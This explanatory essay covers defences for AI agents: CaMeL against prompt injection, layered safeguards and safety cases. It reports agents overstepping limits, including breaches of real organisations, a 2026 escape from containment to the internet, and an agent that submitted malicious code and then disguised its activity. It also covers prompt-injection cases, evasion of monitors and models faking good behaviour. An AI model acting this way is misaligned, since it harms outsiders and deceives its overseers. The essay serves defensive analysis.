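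Permissions alone don't stop prompt injection. An email assistant needs permission to send email, and an outsider's planted instruction may tell it to send something to the wrong person. Guards such as StepGuard try to recognise the bad action when the assistant attempts it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that separates the user's instructions from everything else before the agent starts.

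Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but never the notes. It writes a short program to open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
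2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels every piece of information with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before the document goes out, the software compares these labels with a security policy. The policy might say that a document may go only to people who already have permission to read it. If the address fails this check, the software stops and asks the user.

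Suppose an outsider has edited the notes to tell the assistant to forward the user's other files. This instruction may influence the quarantined model, but the files aren't forwarded, because the program contains no step for forwarding files and the only model that can write the program never receives the instruction. The security guarantee is that untrusted text can't add, remove or reorder steps, however much it influences the model that reads it.

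The text can still affect the information the program handles. If the outsider replaces Bob's address with another, the program will try to send the document there, and only the policy in the fourth step can prevent it. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the policies are, and somebody has to write them for each tool. If a policy interrupts the user too often, the user may start approving everything.

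On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the system completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, while the same kind of agent without protection completed 84%. The guarantee therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. StepGuard reduced its agents' performance less in a different set of tests, but it let some attacks succeed, and no one could predict which ones.

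Some tasks are hard to fit into such a design. If a user says "do whatever the email from my accountant asks", the instructions are in the untrusted text, and the privileged model can't write the steps without reading them. CaMeL also can't stop an outsider who controls an email from making the quarantined model summarise it falsely, because a false summary doesn't break any rule about where information may go.

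A more important limit is that CaMeL treats the user and the privileged model as trusted. It protects an agent from outsiders, but would not by itself stop an agent that exceeds its instructions on its own. In the breaches of summer 2026, no outsider had hijacked the agents. They were trying to complete their operators' tasks, so safety depended mostly on isolation and permissions.

### Three breaches in the summer of 2026

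OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but both boundaries failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated for OpenAI and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. It concluded that the agents that joined the attack were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

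OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitor on these agents. They attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI, whose boundary had failed, did not establish until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

Anthropic's failure was in how it set up its tests. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The misconfigured evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. An isolation rule doesn't protect anything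 if the actual settings don't match it, and a mistake in the settings may go unnoticed until an agent exploits it.

AISI published the fullest of the three accounts, its *Incident Report*, after reviewing 122 runs of a hacking challenge involving seven models. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and, after somebody challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

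In this case the agents did not escape the sandbox, and none tried to break into AISI's other systems. The failure was in what the agents were permitted to do. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

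AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure everything the models could do, so the incident can't show whether those classifiers would have stopped the agents. AISI stresses that the public does not get these models in this form.

The unauthorised activity began on July 25. AISI discovered it on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself, so the agents had up to three days to act. A human reviewer kept the malicious code out of the project by refusing to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it admits that the margin was narrow in several cases.

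Mythos 5 appears to have overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but this rate is a misleading estimate of how often the model behaves this way. The runs were meant to be separate, but open internet access connected them. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so one agent's misconduct made the next agent's more likely.

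In some runs, an error in the task instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond what AISI intended. Fixing the error would have had no downside and would probably have prevented some of the misconduct. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI's main remedy is to apply least privilege more strictly. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. Staff will also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. If agents can reach only the few sites that supply their tools, they have far fewer ways to affect people outside the test. The restriction will make the tests less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. It could also fail to work as intended, as OpenAI's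 isolation did.

Developers can test the boundaries that contain agents in advance, much as they test models. In March 2026 AISI released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the containers that many sandboxes use. The next month it described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

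## Do several layers of protection make up for each other's gaps?

Filters, refusal training, permissions and sandboxes all fail sometimes, so developers use several at once and hope that one will stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it is standard practice in dangerous industries. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, try to make it run reliably, but they also install monitoring to detect faults and prepare emergency plans in case of an accident.

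The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the usual illustration of layered protection. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up, so the position of the holes matters as well as their size.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack that beats one safeguard is no more likely than any other attack to beat the next. The share that gets past all three is then

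0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three safeguards for the same reason, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the safeguards handles well. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

Testing each safeguard separately would show a 10% miss rate in both cases, but about 50 times as many attacks succeed when the safeguards share a weakness. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness would stop few additional attacks.

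| Number of safeguards | Successes per 100,000 attacks, independent failures | Successes per 100,000 attacks, 5% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| 3 | 100 | 5,014 |
| 4 | 10 | 5,001 |

A much less reliable safeguard could do more good than the fourth one in the table. If it missed half of all attacks, but for reasons unrelated to why the other safeguards fail, it would cut the 5,014 successes to about 2,507. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

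Shared weaknesses matter even more when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of attacks, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success when 0.1% of attacks succeed, but only 14 when 5% do.

Developers can measure how much two safeguards' gaps overlap by testing one safeguard on the attacks that beat the other. In Anthropic's replay of red-team prompts, adding an answer classifier to a request classifier cut successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, so the answer classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the request classifier. If it misses far less than a quarter of all attacks when working alone, the two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks.

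### Which measures count as layers?

Miss rates multiply in this way only for safeguards that operate while the system is in use. Red-teaming can help developers improve those safeguards, but it doesn't block attacks itself. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If red-teaming helps the developer halve one filter's miss rate to 5%, that share falls to 0.05%. Counting the red team as a fourth safeguard with a 10% miss rate would instead give 0.01%, a fifth of the correct figure.

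The same is true of explanation tools that researchers use to find faults. But a chain-of-thought monitor counts as a layer if it reads the reasoning while an agent works and can pause the agent in time. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It lists data filtering, post-training, monitoring and access control as interventions on the model or its deployment, and treats pre-deployment evaluation separately, as a way to inform release decisions and help developers improve the other four.

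Data filtering happens long before a model is used, but it still limits what the model can reveal if every other safeguard fails. In the experiments on dangerous biology, filtering and circuit breaking covered some of each other's gaps, but not when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

### What makes safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai examined whether seven AI safety methods, mostly training methods, would fail under each of seven conditions. The table gives their answers for five of the methods. In the first two, a model learns from ratings of its answers by people or AI systems. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal states associated with a concept such as honesty.

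| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay for safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Models learn to fake good behaviour early in training | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
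| AI systems collude | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Training on a narrow bad task spreads to other behaviour | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take the fewest resources to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that used all three would therefore have less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would give. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They know of no developer that has trained a highly capable general model by debate.

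The paper also recommends Bengio's Scientist AI and iterated amplification, a method in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Both would probably make models more expensive or less capable. The case for iterated amplification is weaker than it appears, because the paper's table lists it as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be vulnerable to both.

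Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Its table of yes-or-no answers can't show whether two methods that can both fail when a model is deceptive would fail on the same occasions. But the analysis does give reasons to doubt that failures are independent, and anyone who multiplies miss rates together needs to address those reasons.

Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and adversarial testing, but filters, monitors and red teams can also share weaknesses. One cause is shared training data. A developer that discovers a jailbreak will train both the model and its filter to resist it, and both may then miss an attack very unlike those they were trained on.

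Safeguards can also share gaps when they rely on the same written policy. If a developer uses one document to train the model to refuse harmful requests, train the filter and brief the red team, a harm missing from the document may get past the model and the filter, and the red team may never look for it.

Using one model to judge another creates a further risk, because models from the same family may be misled by the same argument. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring starts with activation probes. Reviewer models then examine an agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. These checks use different evidence, which should reduce the overlap in what they miss. But if the reviewers and investigators come from the same family as the agent, they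 may share some of its blind spots.

When several layers fail together, the hardest cause to notice is an untested assumption they share. In AISI's hacking tests of July 2026, one mistaken belief about how models would treat real people weakened both the agents' instructions and the limits on their internet access.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio, Clare and colleagues support defence in depth in *Second Key Update*, a November 2025 supplement to the International AI Safety Report. They describe four layers: training, safeguards in the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist or recover from harm. They write that all current techniques are flawed, but that layering them can offer much stronger protection.

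They are more cautious about how much protection developers get. They report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because developers build and release models too quickly for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions. The threats also keep changing. One study they cite collected more than 60,000 successful prompt injections from the public.

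Bengio and colleagues also see some evidence that attacks are coming to take fewer resources relative to defences. In one experiment, as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. If a developer built both an assistant and its monitor from a base model trained on such documents, the documents might compromise both.

Methods for interpreting models' internal states can fail for different reasons than checks on text, so they might catch some of what those checks all miss. The full 2026 report found little use of these methods in production, which means developers mostly lacked this layer of protection. Anthropic and Google now use activation probes, which provide part of it.

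Protections outside the AI system, such as the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, are even less likely to share the system's faults. The Swiss cheese picture is probably most accurate when these are combined with protections inside the system.

### Arguing that a combination is enough

A developer that uses several safeguards still has to decide whether they are good enough together. Companies in aviation and nuclear power often use a safety case to argue that theirs are. Shah and colleagues adopt the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The environment is part of the claim, so a safety case for a chatbot would not justify giving the same model control of a computer.

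*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that both developers and government regulators use safety cases for advanced AI. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that a model cannot do anything dangerous enough to matter. Once tests show that it can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards control the danger. Anthropic noted in a 2024 post on safety cases that it was not yet obvious how to make that argument for some threats from AI systems with sophisticated strategic abilities.

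### From red-teaming to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an argument. Three of the six researchers work at AISI, and the others' affiliations include Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the paper, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant will not add more than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

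The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them while the developer records how long this takes. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). This gives a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours or days.

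The red team attacks the refusal training and the classifiers together, so the time it takes to get past them already reflects any weakness the two share. This is a considerable advantage over multiplying separate miss rates. Account bans are an exception, because constant bans would interrupt the red team's work. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks.

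The developer then converts these times into harm. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

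Safeguards enter the calculation by using up the attacker's time:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker using an assistant without safeguards makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success and may give up first.

In an invented example, five attackers a year each give up after 100 days, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The red team finds that an attacker must spend an extra 60 days evading the safeguards to get 40 days' worth of requests answered. An attacker facing the safeguards therefore has a 2% chance of success after 100 days, the same as an attacker with an unprotected assistant has after 40 days.

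| | Chance of success within 100 days | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | $50 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 10% | $500 million |
| Protected assistant | 2% | $100 million |

The protected assistant adds $50 million a year in expected damage. If the developer's limit is $60 million, it can release the assistant.

The argument also covers the period after release, because the public may find jailbreaks that the red team missed. The red team keeps working and searches for jailbreaks that others have shared or put up for sale. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers need time to use what they learn. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin of two months.

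This margin depends on the simulation's settings, and Clymer and colleagues say the one-month deadline is arbitrary. If a jailbreak let somebody cause serious harm within a few days, the developer would be too late to prevent it. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

The hypothetical developer trains both the assistant and the classifiers on each newly discovered jailbreak and updates them every 24 hours, so these repairs may also leave both with the same unknown gaps. Continued red-teaming should reveal some of them.

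The weakest step is converting time to harm. Experts have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they will do. If a successful attack in the example did $1.5 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, the assistant would add $75 million of harm a year and exceed the limit, even with the same safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right as long as developers publish a range of results instead of one reassuring number.

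Outside testers such as AISI could repeat the red-teaming if the developer gave them access. The estimates of harm are harder to check, because nobody can run an experiment to count future attackers. Independent specialists could review the estimates, and government agencies that investigate real plots might know more than the developer about how many people attempt attacks and how soon they give up.

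One piece of evidence in the example is also out of date. Clymer and colleagues argue that the assistant will behave in use as it did in testing, partly because the models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models have since become much better at recognising tests. The argument has some other support, since a model would need a reason to help novices cause large-scale harm, but a developer making this case today would need new evidence.

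### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of proposed safeguards. Developers should first make misbehaviour less likely by cleaning the training tasks and penalising models that exploit flaws in them. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which work must stop. The automated graders used in training should not see the chain of thought, so that it remains useful to monitors.

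Next, to test containment, developers should have partly trained models attack the sandbox and every service the new model might reach, then fix any weaknesses this exposes. Finally, a live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Tamper-proof records would stop an agent or a careless employee from altering the evidence.

An incident at OpenAI offers some evidence that these layers can cover for each other. In September 2026, a model in training escaped its containment and reached the internet, but the company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, Business Today reports. By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and increasingly on alignment and system-level controls as models get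 broader access. Each stage requires a new safety review.

OpenAI's guidelines are specific about what developers should do, but their weakest step is concluding from a list of good practices that a training run is safe enough. A developer could follow all of them and still not know how often its model would get past both the sandbox and the monitor. Clymer and colleagues at least show how a change in red-team results would change the estimate of harm. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. Counting only successful attempts would hide how often only the last working layer stopped a model.

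The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for releasing the model.

### Who can check the argument?

OpenAI's guidelines give approval power to the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so the decision does not depend on one level of management. OpenAI has since said its internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee, may review such decisions.

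Internal checks work only if employees feel able to object. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements, which is a reason to want checks that do not depend on OpenAI's staff.

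In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internal states. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
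3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims support one another less than you would expect from their number. If a model could plan subversion without detectable reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence, because the model might have behaved well only when it expected misbehavior to be caught. Apollo's work on the fourth claim may therefore matter most.

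Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

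Governments could require more, but so far they have mostly chosen not to. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and offers to help developers establish better ones, but does not seek to make them mandatory. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, using figures that outsiders cannot currently verify, and that they do not say how the limits would be enforced.
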